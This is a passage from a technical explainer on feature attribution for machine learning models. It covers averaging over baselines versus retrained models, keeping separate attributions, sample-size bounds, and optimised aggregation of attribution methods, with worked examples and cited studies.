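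Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically, has verified this argument along with about 300 other theorems and lemmas. The verified proof of the main theorem assumes the Rashomon property and no other axiom, so it doesn't establish that any real training procedure has the property. The preprint argues that randomised training generally does, but part of the argument is informal, namely the claim that two features almost never get exactly equal scores.

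The numerical results depend on further axioms about boosted trees, which Lean can't verify. For a correlation of 0.9, these axioms imply that the model uses the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as its partner, but in simulations the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three.

Averaging over baselines does not affect the main premise, because it changes only how one scores a model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal throughout the data, so that $f=x_1$ and $f'=x_2$ predict almost equally well. At the input $(1,1)$, with any number of baselines whose mean is $(0,0)$, the averaged attributions are $(1,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,1)$ for $f'$.

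The preprint's remedy, DASH, averages over $M$ independently retrained models instead. In this example, the average is a tie, $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so DASH gains stability but loses completeness. The variance of the averaged score falls as $1/M$.

One formula separates the two kinds of averaging. Let $F$ be a randomly trained model, scored with $n$ independently drawn baselines. By the law of total variance, the variance of feature $j$'s score is

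$$\operatorname{Var}_F\big[\Phi_j(F,\mu,x)\big]+\frac1n\,\mathbb E_F\Big[\operatorname{Var}_B\big[\phi_j(F,B,x)\big]\Big].$$

Adding baselines reduces only the second term. Averaging over $M$ models, each with its own baselines, divides the whole expression by $M$. If the variance between models is 4 and the variance between baselines is 9, the total variance with one model and one baseline is 13. Using 100 baselines reduces it to 4.09, and adding more can't bring it below 4. With 25 models and 100 baselines for each, it is about 0.16.

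An experiment on breast cancer data in *The Attribution Impossibility* shows a similar gap. A pair of features counts as unstable if their order flips in more than 10% of comparisons.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| the 50 background rows, with one fixed network | 47 (11%) |
| the 200 background rows, with one fixed network | 18 (4%) |
| the network, retrained 20 times | 380 (87%) |

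The last figure may be too high, because the preprint's experiments generally changed the test set along with the seed. For boosted trees, holding the test set fixed cut the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. That still leaves far more disagreement between models than between sets of baselines.

The evidence for DASH on the least stable pair is weaker than it looks. The order flipped 44.8% of the time with one model, 29.8% with 25 and never with 50. But only 50 models were available, so if the ensembles were drawn without replacement, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models and the order could not flip. By the preprint's formula, it would take about 120 models to bring this pair's flip rate down to 5%.

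Averaging over models also changes what the scores describe. If a bank has deployed $f=x_1$, an applicant gains nothing by raising $x_2$, even though the average over models gives $x_2$ half the credit. DASH suits a researcher who wants to know which features models of this kind tend to use. Disagreement between retrained models doesn't matter to an applicant, because only the deployed model will score the next application.

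## Keeping the separate attributions instead of their mean

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on pairs of models with identical scores. But a user who explains an input against $K$ baselines has $K$ lists of scores before averaging, and two models with the same mean scores can differ in the separate lists. In the earlier example with baselines 1, 2 and 3, the model that rises near the input and the mirror-image model that falls there both had a mean score of 0. The separate scores are $-\tfrac13$, 0 and $\tfrac13$ for the rising model and $\tfrac13$, 0 and $-\tfrac13$ for the falling one, so a user who keeps them can tell the two models apart.

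This works only if the user also records which score belongs to which baseline. The two models produce the same three numbers in opposite orders, so their scores have the same median, variance (2/27) and histogram. From the spread, the user could tell that there are large differences between the scores behind the mean of 0, but not which of the two models they have.

### Spread and clusters

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) call the comparison with one baseline a single-reference game. They warn that a feature's scores may have opposite signs in different games and cancel when averaged, so they recommend checking the scores' variance and interquartile range before relying on a mean.

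One of their examples is a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. It predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012. The hour's averaged score for this prediction was only 3, compared with 47 for the temperature, yet the hour had the largest absolute score in over 60% of the single-baseline comparisons. Over the full test set, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's mean score ran from 0.0 to 5.1, so the mean is small even allowing for sampling error, but it describes the individual scores poorly.

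To summarize the separate attributions, Merrick and Taly ran k-means clustering on them, which groups baselines that produce similar scores:

| Share of baselines | Mean prediction for these baselines | Score of the hour | Score of the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
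| All | 151 | 3 | 47 |

The hour adds 140 rentals to the prediction compared with the quietest group and subtracts 247 compared with the busiest. A second model, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low score. Education's averaged attribution was −0.01, but its attribution was +0.08 in a cluster with 28.0% of the baselines and −0.47 in one with 2.1%.

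The user chooses the number of clusters, and Merrick and Taly say they chose five arbitrarily. One cluster gives the mean, as many clusters as baselines gives the separate attributions, and any number in between gives a set of averages. The clusters describe the comparisons much better than the overall mean does, but a bicycle company can't tell from the table whether the model predicts more rentals at 10 p.m. than at 9 p.m. This is because the baselines in a cluster may come from any hour, and they differ from the explained row in other features too.

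*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) groups by the features' values instead of the scores. It splits the feature space step by step, as a decision tree does, into regions where different explanation methods agree. In the paper's example, the model is $3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_1$ is standard normal and $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The effect of $x_1$ on its own averages to zero over the whole space, but it is $3x_1$ where $x_2=1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2=-1$.

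The effect on baseline Shapley values is easy to work out. The score of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac32\,(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2).$$

For an input with $x_2=1$, this is $3(x_1-b_1)$ against baselines with $b_2=1$ and zero against baselines with $b_2=-1$. The average is $1.5x_1$ over all baselines and $3x_1$ over the matching region. Averaging only over that region removes the interference from $x_2$, but at $x_1=-1$ the score is still −3 even though the slope in $x_1$ is +3. To recover the slope, the user again has to divide each separate score by its displacement.

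### Models that no distant baseline can tell apart

The separate attributions contain more information than their mean, but the impossibility theorem still applies to them if all the baselines are far from the input.

Let the input be $x=0$ with $\delta=0.5$, and consider a model that rises near the input and then returns to its starting value:

$$f_0(t)=\begin{cases}t & 0\le t\le 0.5\\ 1-t & 0.5<t\le 1\\ 0 & t>1\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } f_0(-t)=-f_0(t).$$

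Let $f_1=-f_0$, which falls near the input. Both models output 0 at the input and at any baseline $b$ at a distance of 1 or more, so by completeness the score for $b$ is $0-0=0$. Every separate score is therefore zero for both models, however many such baselines the user has.

No summary of the scores can then help, because the mean, median and variance of a list of zeros are all zero. Reweighting doesn't help either, even if the weights depend on the model, as in Weighted Integrated Gradients, because every weighted mean of zeros is zero. These models are also hardly more complicated than the earlier pair. A network can compute $f_0$ with four ReLU units:

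$$f_0(t)=-\max(0,t+1)+2\max(0,t+0.5)-2\max(0,t-0.5)+\max(0,t-1).$$

The same idea gives a general result. Suppose every baseline lies at least $\delta+\eta$ away from the input in feature $j$, for some $\eta>0$. With finitely many baselines outside the neighbourhood, such an $\eta$ always exists. Choose any piecewise linear behaviour $g$ inside the neighbourhood and any number $c$. Outside, let the function run in a straight line to the value $g(x_j)-c$ over a distance $\eta$, and stay at that value from there on. Each baseline then gives feature $j$ the score

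$$g(x_j)-\big(g(x_j)-c\big)=c,$$

and gives every other feature zero. A rising, a falling and a flat model can therefore share all $K$ lists of scores. By the argument used for the mean, any rule based on these lists has a specificity and a sensitivity that sum to at most one.

This result needs a slightly richer model class than the result for the averaged attribution, where one free slope outside the neighbourhood was enough. The class must also contain functions that bend a second time on each side and then stay flat, and the stretch before that bend may have to be steep if $\eta$ is small. A user who can't rule out models with the free slope will rarely have grounds to rule out models with the second bend.

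Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that Shapley values do not depend on the local neighbourhood of the explained point, although many people believe they do. The calculation runs the model only on mixtures of input and baseline values. Integrated Gradients does pass through the neighbourhood. Along the line from the baseline 1 to the input 0, the slope of $f_0$ is −1 on the first half and +1 on the second, and the reverse holds for $f_1$. But Integrated Gradients adds the two halves, and they cancel. To learn the local slope, a user would have to keep the gradients from the end of the path, which hardly depend on the choice of baseline.

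Scores can also change while the model's local behaviour stays the same. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared explanations of the same point for models trained on two datasets that differed only in a distant group of examples. The SHAP attributions changed considerably, while those from LIME and the paper's own variance-based method stayed stable. Separate attributions would at least help locate such a change. In an additive model, for example, the scores would change only for baselines whose feature values lie in the altered range.

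A baseline inside the neighbourhood can distinguish $f_0$ from $f_1$. If a user adds the baseline 0.25 to the distant ones, its separate score is −0.25 for $f_0$ and +0.25 for $f_1$. Keeping the attributions separate can therefore reveal a difference that all the distant baselines miss, even if only one baseline is close. But an averaged attribution falls under the impossibility theorem if even one of its baselines is distant.

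### When a few baselines determine the whole curve

Distant baselines can be informative if the user knows the function's shape. In an additive model, the separate score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)-f_j(b_j)$, so each baseline gives one point on the feature's curve, up to a constant shared by all points. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP scores likewise recover the component functions of an additive model, however the features depend on one another.

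Suppose the user knows that $f_j$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$. Then $d$ baselines with distinct values $b_1,\dots,b_d$ in this feature, all different from the input's value $x$, determine $f_j$ up to a constant. To see this, let $p$ and $q$ be two such polynomials that give the same scores, and define

$$r(t)=\big(p(t)-q(t)\big)-\big(p(x)-q(x)\big).$$

The polynomial $r$ is zero at $t=x$, and also at every $b_k$ because $p(x)-p(b_k)=q(x)-q(b_k)$. So $r$ has $d+1$ distinct roots but a degree of at most $d$, which is possible only if it is zero everywhere. Then $p$ and $q$ differ by a constant, so they have the same slope at every point.

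The mean supplies only one equation for the same $d$ unknown coefficients. With the input at 0 and baselines at 1 and 2, take two quadratics:

| Function | Score against 1 | Score against 2 | Averaged score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3t-t^2$ | −2 | −2 | −2 | +3 |
| $-2t+2t^2$ | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

Both functions get the same averaged score, although one rises at the input and the other falls. From the separate scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, a user can compute the slope as $-2s_1+\tfrac12s_2$, which gives $4-1=3$ for the first function and $0-2=-2$ for the second.

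Estimating the slope from separate attributions depends heavily on assuming the right degree, and the error from a wrong degree grows as the baselines move away from the input. For example, $f(t)=t+0.01t^3$ rises everywhere and has slope 1 at the input 0. The baselines 1 and 2 give scores of −1.01 and −2.08, and fitting a quadratic to them gives an estimated slope of 0.98. The baselines 10 and 11 give scores of −20 and −24.31, and the estimated slope becomes −0.1. The cubic term is small near the input, but it makes up half of the output at 10. In general, leaving out a term $et^3$ shifts the estimated slope at 0 by $-e\,b_1b_2$, so moving both baselines ten times further away makes the error a hundred times larger.

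The method also fails when features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features, so additivity can't safely be assumed. In the product model $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$ give $x_1$ scores of 3 and −4. The quadratic through the corresponding points has a slope of 1.75 at the input, but the true slope is 3.

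The separate scores can at least reveal a false assumption. If the user adds the baseline $(0,1)$, $x_1$ scores $\tfrac12\times2\times4=4$ against it, but 3 against $(0,0)$. Both baselines have the same value of $x_1$, so in an additive model the two scores would be equal. An extra baseline, beyond the $d$ that the polynomial needs, provides a check on the degree. Averaging removes both checks. But passing them doesn't prove the assumptions, because $f_0$ and $f_1$ both look exactly like a constant in every such check with distant baselines, and so pass.

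### Baselines that change one feature

To keep interactions from distorting a feature's score, a user can choose baselines that match the input in every other feature. Suppose $b$ differs from $x$ only in feature $j$. With baseline Shapley values, switching any other feature changes nothing, and switching feature $j$ always changes the output from $f(b)$ to $f(x)$. With Integrated Gradients, every other feature has a displacement of zero and scores zero, and by completeness feature $j$ gets the rest. Under either method,

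$$\phi_j(f,b,x)=f(x)-f(b),\qquad \phi_i(f,b,x)=0\ \text{ for } i\ne j.$$

This is a special case of the formulas that Sundararajan and Najmi give for the two methods. It holds for any model with any interactions (for Integrated Gradients, as long as completeness holds), and it amounts to running the model at $b$ and comparing the output with the output at $x$. There is no credit to divide among the features, so the attribution method adds nothing to the two evaluations.

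For the product model at $(2,3)$, the baseline $(2.1,3)$ gives $x_1$ a score of $6-6.3=-0.3$. The score is negative because the output is higher at the baseline, so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. The baseline $(1.9,3)$ gives $6-5.7=+0.3$, so lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3. Each score is a correct answer to a recourse question, but their average is 0, so averaging makes even perfectly chosen baselines useless for recourse.

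### How many direct queries are enough

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has chosen a task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform more complicated attribution methods. A finite number of evaluations can't guarantee a correct answer for an arbitrary model, because the output could spike between two tested values. A bound $L$ on the slope rules out narrow spikes and makes it easy to calculate how many evaluations a guarantee requires.

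In the spurious-feature test, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest response that counts. The user draws $n$ values of the feature uniformly between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$, evaluates the model at each, and concludes that the model responds to the feature if any output differs from $f(x)$. If the model ignores the feature, the user never concludes that it responds, so the specificity is 1.

For the sensitivity, let $t^*$ be a value at which the output differs from $f(x)$ by at least $\varepsilon$. By the slope bound, the output also differs from $f(x)$ at every value less than $\varepsilon/L$ away from $t^*$. This responsive interval is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide and the neighbourhood is $2\delta$ wide, so each draw seems to land in the interval with probability $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$.

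That figure is too high if $t^*$ lies at the edge of the neighbourhood, because half of the interval then falls outside. A function that stays flat up to $x_j+\delta-\varepsilon/L$ and rises with slope $L$ from there reaches exactly $\varepsilon$ at the edge. A draw detects it with probability $\varepsilon/(2L\delta)$, half of the first figure. The probability is never lower than this, because the half of the interval that points towards $x_j$ always lies inside the neighbourhood. Therefore

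$$\mathrm{Sens}\ \ge\ 1-\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2L\delta}\Big)^n,\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{2L\delta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{p}{\alpha}$$

draws per feature are enough to get the verdicts for all $p$ features right with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose a model has 10 features, $L\delta/\varepsilon=200$, and the user accepts a 5% chance of any error. The formula gives $400\times\ln200\approx2{,}120$ draws per feature, or 21,201 evaluations including the one at the input. With the incorrect hit probability, the user would stop at 1,060 draws per feature. The chance of missing a response at the edge would then be about 7% instead of the intended 0.5%. If all ten features responded only at the edge, the chance of missing at least one would be about 52%.

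With a slope bound, equally spaced values are more efficient than random draws. If the user places 202 of them across the neighbourhood, including both ends, adjacent values are $2\delta/201$ apart. Every possible $t^*$ is then less than $\varepsilon/L=\delta/200$ away from a tested value, so the test cannot miss a response of size $\varepsilon$. Testing ten features this way takes $10\times202+1=2{,}021$ evaluations and gives certain verdicts.

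Computing exact baseline Shapley values for 10 features requires the model's output for all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of input and baseline values. The spurious-feature test takes 2,021 evaluations, which is fewer than exact Shapley values require for two baselines. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 features, and testing each with the same grid would take about 30 million evaluations, whereas Integrated Gradients scores all of them with a few hundred gradients. To check for a watermark, however, the user can fade it in and out and treat its strength as a single feature instead of testing every pixel, which takes 203 evaluations.

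Recourse needs one more assumption, because its two hypotheses meet at a tie, and no finite sample can settle which side of a tie a model is on. Suppose the mean output above the present value differs from the mean output below it by at least $\gamma$. The user draws $n$ pairs of values, one from each side, and takes the sign of the mean difference in output. Each difference lies between $-2L\delta$ and $2L\delta$, so by Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far the mean of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expectation) the sign is wrong with probability at most

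$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\gamma^2}{8L^2\delta^2}\Big).$$

If $L\delta$ is five times $\gamma$, ten features with a total error of 5% take 1,060 pairs of evaluations each, or 21,200 evaluations in total. For an applicant with a specific change in mind, such as earning 1,000 more, two evaluations are enough. The applicant usually can't run the model, which is one reason to want an explanation from the bank, but a bank that can compute attributions can also make those two evaluations.

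## What averaging provably does: smaller sampling error and cancelled noise

Averaging has benefits that hold for every model. As the number of random baselines grows, the mean score approaches a limit. The mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the single-baseline scores, and independent errors in those scores cancel. But these results don't show how far the limit is from the quantity the user wants, such as the slope at the input.

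### How many baselines are enough

Suppose a user draws $K$ baselines independently from $\mu$ and averages the scores of feature $j$. The limit is the averaged attribution $\Phi_j$. If every score lies between $-b$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) uses, gives

$$\Pr\Big(\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_j(f,B_k,x)-\Phi_j\Big|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{K\varepsilon^2}{2b^2}\Big).$$

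The right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ once

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\alpha .$$

For baseline Shapley values of a model with output between 0 and 1, $b=1$ is enough, because each score is an average of the changes in output from switching one feature, and each change is between -1 and 1. To keep the error within 0.05 with 95% probability, $K = 800\ln 40$, or about 2,950 baselines, is enough. Keeping the errors for ten features within 0.05 at once, with the same probability, takes $800\ln 400$, or about 4,790. In an additive model, a quarter as many baselines are enough, because the score $f_j(x_j)-f_j(B_j)$ varies over a range of width 1 instead of 2.

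Exact baseline Shapley values for ten features need up to 1,024 evaluations per baseline, so 4,794 baselines would take about 4.9 million evaluations. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied Hoeffding's inequality to random samples of a player's marginal contributions. The same method works here if the user draws a random feature order with each baseline. The change in output when feature $j$ switches from its baseline value to its input value still lies between −1 and 1, and its expectation is still $\Phi_j$, so the required number of draws stays the same. Each draw now takes at most 11 evaluations, or about 53,000 in total.

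For Integrated Gradients, an output between 0 and 1 does not limit the individual scores. Completeness limits their sum, but large positive and negative scores can cancel within it. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\big(100\,(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Along the whole line between them the two features are equal and the output is 0.5. The slope in $x_1$, however, is 50 everywhere on the line, and the slope in $x_2$ is −50. The Integrated Gradients scores are therefore $(50,-50)$, while the baseline Shapley values are about $(-0.25,\,0.25)$.

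A bound $L$ on the slope restores a finite range for the scores, since a displacement of at most 1 then gives a score between $-L$ and $L$. But the required number of baselines grows with $L^2$, so for $L=50$ it is about 7.4 million instead of 2,950. The sampling algorithm of Erion and colleagues needs the same bound even for a model with one feature, because each draw uses the slope at a single point, and that slope can be very large where the output changes sharply.

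### Estimating the error from the scores themselves

These numbers are worst cases. The scores usually vary much less than their range allows, and the user can measure their standard deviation $\sigma$ from the sample. *SHAP@k* (2023) describes a 95% confidence interval of $\pm1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt K$, which it credits to Merrick and Taly. If $\sigma=0.2$, then $(1.96\times0.2/0.05)^2\approx62$ baselines are enough to keep the error within 0.05 at that confidence level.

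The shortcut relies on the sample's spread being close to the true spread. Suppose one baseline in a hundred gives an Integrated Gradients score of 10 and all the others give 0. The limit is 0.1, but a sample of 62 misses the rare baseline with probability $0.99^{62}\approx54\%$. When that happens, all 62 scores are 0, and the resulting interval has width zero and excludes 0.1.

People often use fewer baselines than either calculation suggests. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 random training rows, according to *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022). In the worst case, 100 baselines guarantee an error of at most 0.27 with 95% probability, on an output that runs only from 0 to 1.

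Yuan and colleagues tested how the size of the background set affects SHAP values, using a network that predicted deaths from the records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They drew 100 different background sets of each size and recomputed the SHAP values for each set. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable. With independent sampling, the expected factor is 10. The ranking of the variables stabilized more slowly. On a measure of exact order, where identical rankings score 1, the average agreement between two background sets rose only from 0.432 to 0.644. The most and least important variables kept their places better than those in the middle. The study covered only one network and one dataset, but this pattern would be expected when several variables have nearly equal importance, because small errors can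 swap them.

### Better-placed baselines

Random draws leave gaps and clumps, so a carefully chosen subset of rows can represent a dataset better than a random one of the same size. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning to choose the rows. This algorithm looks for a small subset on which the means of a large family of smooth functions stay close to their means on the full data. If the model's output behaves like these functions, its mean over the subset and the averaged attribution will also be close to their values on the full data.

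They support this with a bound, which states that if the output never exceeds $C$ in size, replacing the full data with the subset changes the mean output by at most $C$ times the distance between the two smoothed densities. The distance is the square root of the integrated squared difference. This bound can fail when the data cover a wide range. For example, if one set of baselines is spread evenly from 0 to 8 and another from 8 to 16, and the model outputs 1 on the first interval and −1 on the second, the mean outputs differ by 2. The densities differ by 1/8 over a length of 16, so the distance is $\sqrt{16/64}=0.5$. Since $C=1$, the bound is also 0.5, which is too small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound becomes valid when multiplied by the square root of the region's volume, which is 4 here. This factor can be very large when there are many features, so the support for the method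 comes mainly from the experiments.

In experiments on five tabular datasets, thinning cut the error of SHAP values and of a related measure of global importance by 20–45% compared with random rows. For expected gradients, it cut the error by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on CIFAR-10. Random sampling needed two to three times as many rows to do equally well. Thinning 20,000 rows to 128 takes less than a second, which is negligible next to the half hour it took to compute SHAP values for about 9,000 inputs with 128 background rows. Clustering often did worse than thinning, which fits the earlier point that cluster centres define a different baseline distribution.

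Baniecki and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean the same attribution computed with the full validation data. Their results therefore show faster convergence to $\Phi_j$, but not whether $\Phi_j$ answers a user's question. If a rising model and a falling model both have an averaged score of 0, thinning makes the estimates converge to 0 faster, but the user still can't tell the two models apart from that score.

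### Better than the typical baseline, but not the best one

Suppose the user has some target in mind and measures the error of an attribution with a convex function $\mathcal E$, such as the squared or absolute distance from the target. Convex means that the error of a mixture is never larger than the same mixture of the errors. Jensen's inequality then gives the guarantee in one line:

$$\mathcal E(\Phi)=\mathcal E\big(\mathbb E_{B\sim\mu}[\phi(B)]\big)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{B\sim\mu}\big[\mathcal E(\phi(B))\big].$$

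The averaged attribution is at least as good, on average, as the attribution from a single baseline drawn at random from $\mu$. For squared error, the average improvement equals the variance of the single-baseline scores, so averaging helps most where those scores vary most.

In the product model $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$ gave $x_1$ the scores 3 and −4. If the target is the slope of 3, the squared errors are 0 and 49, with a mean of 24.5, while the averaged score of −0.5 has a squared error of 12.25. Averaging therefore halves the expected squared error of picking one of the two baselines at random, although using only $(0,0)$ would, by luck, have given no error.

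The guarantee covers only convex errors. In recourse, the error that matters is whether a score gives the wrong direction for changing a feature, and this error is not convex. For example, if raising a feature would raise the output and three baselines give it scores of 1, 1 and −5, a baseline chosen at random gives the right direction two times out of three. The average score is −1, which has the wrong sign. The guarantee also doesn't cover deletion tests, because they depend on the order of the scores, which a small change in one score can reverse.

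There is some direct evidence that averaging still helps on such tests. In an additional experiment, Tran and colleagues took IDGI, a refinement of Integrated Gradients that normally uses one baseline, and averaged it over their six artificial baselines. Deletion improved from 0.0695 to 0.0526 and Overlap from 0.5323 to 0.6121. Replacing the equal weights with fitness weights improved them only slightly more, to 0.0501 and 0.6198. About nine tenths of the total gain therefore came from using several baselines rather than from the fitness weights.

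### Noise cancels, bias stays

Let $t$ be the number the user wants, and write the score against the $k$-th random baseline as

$$\phi_j(f,B_k,x)=t+\beta+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \beta=\Phi_j-t .$$

The bias $\beta$ is the same for every baseline. The noise $\varepsilon_k$ is whatever remains, and it has mean zero by construction. No assumption about the model goes into this, only that the mean and variance exist. If the baselines are independent draws and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $K$ scores has the expected squared error

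$$\beta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With a bias of 0.3 and a $\sigma$ of 0.6, the mean squared error is $0.09+0.36=0.45$ for one baseline and $0.09+0.036=0.126$ for ten. More baselines can bring it closer to 0.09 but not below.

Less squared error can still mean worse advice. Suppose the target is $t=0.1$, so that raising the feature helps a little, and the bias is −0.3. The scores then centre on −0.2. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the mean has the right sign shrinks as the number of baselines grows:

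| Baselines | Expected squared error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.126 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0936 | 0.04% |
| limit | 0.09 | 0 |

With 100 baselines, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about −0.32 to −0.08. It excludes zero and looks convincing, but it measures uncertainty about $\Phi_j$, not about the correct answer, which is 0.1.

The impossibility theorem implies that no fixed baseline distribution keeps the bias small for every model in a rich class. Its proof constructs two models with the same score $c$ whose slopes at the input are $+M$ and $-M$. Their biases, $c-M$ and $c+M$, differ by $2M$, so at least one has magnitude $M$ or more. The bias is therefore unbounded over a class that allows arbitrarily steep models.

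Averaging can also remove useful information that the formula counts as noise. In the earlier example, the rising and falling models both had a mean score of 0. Their separate scores are pure noise under the formula, but only those scores distinguished the two models.

### Noise in the gradients

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of noise. In deep networks, the gradient can fluctuate rapidly along the path, and Integrated Gradients adds up the fluctuations. The method draws further baselines at random positions $s$ on the line from a first baseline $b$ ($s=0$) to the input ($s=1$), then averages the Integrated Gradients scores over them.

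A baseline at position $s$ collects slopes only from $s$ onwards. The slope at position $\alpha$ therefore counts for the share of baselines that lie before it, $G(\alpha)=\Pr(s\le\alpha)$, and the average becomes a single weighted integral:

$$(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

This saves a lot of computation. The user evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and weights it by $G$, instead of sampling baselines. For smooth models, the error shrinks like $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ for random sampling.

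To analyze the variance, Kamalov and colleagues treat the slope at each point of the path as a smooth signal plus independent random noise. Weighting by $G$ multiplies the variance of the score by $\int_0^1G(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$. For uniformly drawn positions, $G(\alpha)=\alpha$ and the factor is 1/3. In simulations with three simple functions and artificial noise, the measured variance ratios were between 0.334 and 0.340. The simulations used the kind of noise that the theorem assumes, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that real networks behave this way.

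The reduction also comes partly from shrinking the score. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the weights multiply the score by $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$. The noise shrinks only to $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.577$ of its former size, so it grows by about 15% relative to the score. No other choice of positions avoids this when the slope is constant, because $\big(\int G\big)^2\le\int G^2$ for every $G$. Placing all the baselines next to the input would bring the variance close to zero, but it would also bring the scores close to zero. The method can still be worth using if the slopes near $b$ are noisier or less relevant than those near the input, because it gives the slopes near $b$ less weight.

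### Choosing the weights by optimisation

An equal-weights average treats a good attribution and a bad one alike. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead compute the best weights for each prediction. They combine the outputs of different methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, into

$$\phi^\omega=\sum_{i=1}^k\omega_i\phi^i,\qquad \omega_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\omega_i=1 .$$

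They judge the result by a measure of the form $Q(\phi)=\mathbb E\,\|\gamma_1\phi-\gamma_2\|^2$, where $\gamma_1$ extracts something from the scores and $\gamma_2$ is what it should equal. One example is infidelity. They replace a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy, and infidelity is the mean squared difference between the drop in the model's output and the sum of the scores in that region. Another example is average sensitivity, which measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

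Because the weights sum to one, the error of the mixture is the same mixture of the separate errors $e_i=\gamma_1\phi^i-\gamma_2$, and so

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_{i,l}\omega_i\,\omega_l\,\mathbb E[e_i^{\top}e_l].$$

This is a convex quadratic function of the weights, which standard software minimises in a fraction of a second once someone has estimated the expectations from a sample of perturbations. (For average sensitivity, $\gamma_2$ itself changes with the weights, but the function is still quadratic and convex.)

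The cross terms $\mathbb E[e_i^{\top}e_l]$ determine how much a mixture can gain. Suppose one attribution has a mean squared error of 4 and another has 1:

| Weights (first, second) | Error if the cross term is −1 | Error if the cross term is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| only the first | 4 | 4 |
| only the second | 1 | 1 |
| equal | 0.75 | 2 |
| inversely proportional to error (0.2, 0.8) | 0.48 | 1.28 |
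| optimal | 0.43 (2/7, 5/7) | 1 (0, 1) |

Even the equal-weights average has a smaller error than either attribution when their errors tend to cancel. When the errors tend to coincide, the best mixture gives the worse attribution zero weight, and the equal-weights average has twice the error of the better attribution. That is still below the two attributions' mean error of 2.5, as convexity requires.

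Decker and colleagues prove two theorems. One is the convexity result again, with an exact formula for the gap in terms of how much the attributions disagree. It does not by itself promise an improvement on the best method. That follows from the optimisation, because putting all the weight on one method is among the permitted choices. The other theorem concerns weights estimated from $m$ random perturbations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their error exceeds the smallest possible error by at most

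$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error any attribution can have. With seven methods, $\delta=0.05$ and the 50 perturbations used in the experiments, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest squared error. The bound is uninformative until the number of perturbations, $m$, exceeds about 770. The theorem shows that the estimated weights become nearly optimal as $m$ grows, but the evidence that 50 perturbations are enough comes from the experiments.

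Those experiments scored 500 ImageNet pictures with 200 new perturbations each. Lower infidelity is better:

| Network | Best single method | Equal-weights mean | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The equal-weights mean did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though only slightly on three. Optimised weights beat it by 7–13%. When scored by average sensitivity, the equal-weights mean did worse on four of the five networks, and weights optimised for that measure again came first on all of them. The gains also held in tests that replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of blurring them. The best weights varied from image to image, often over almost the whole range from 0 to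 1, so a user can't find good weights once and reuse them.

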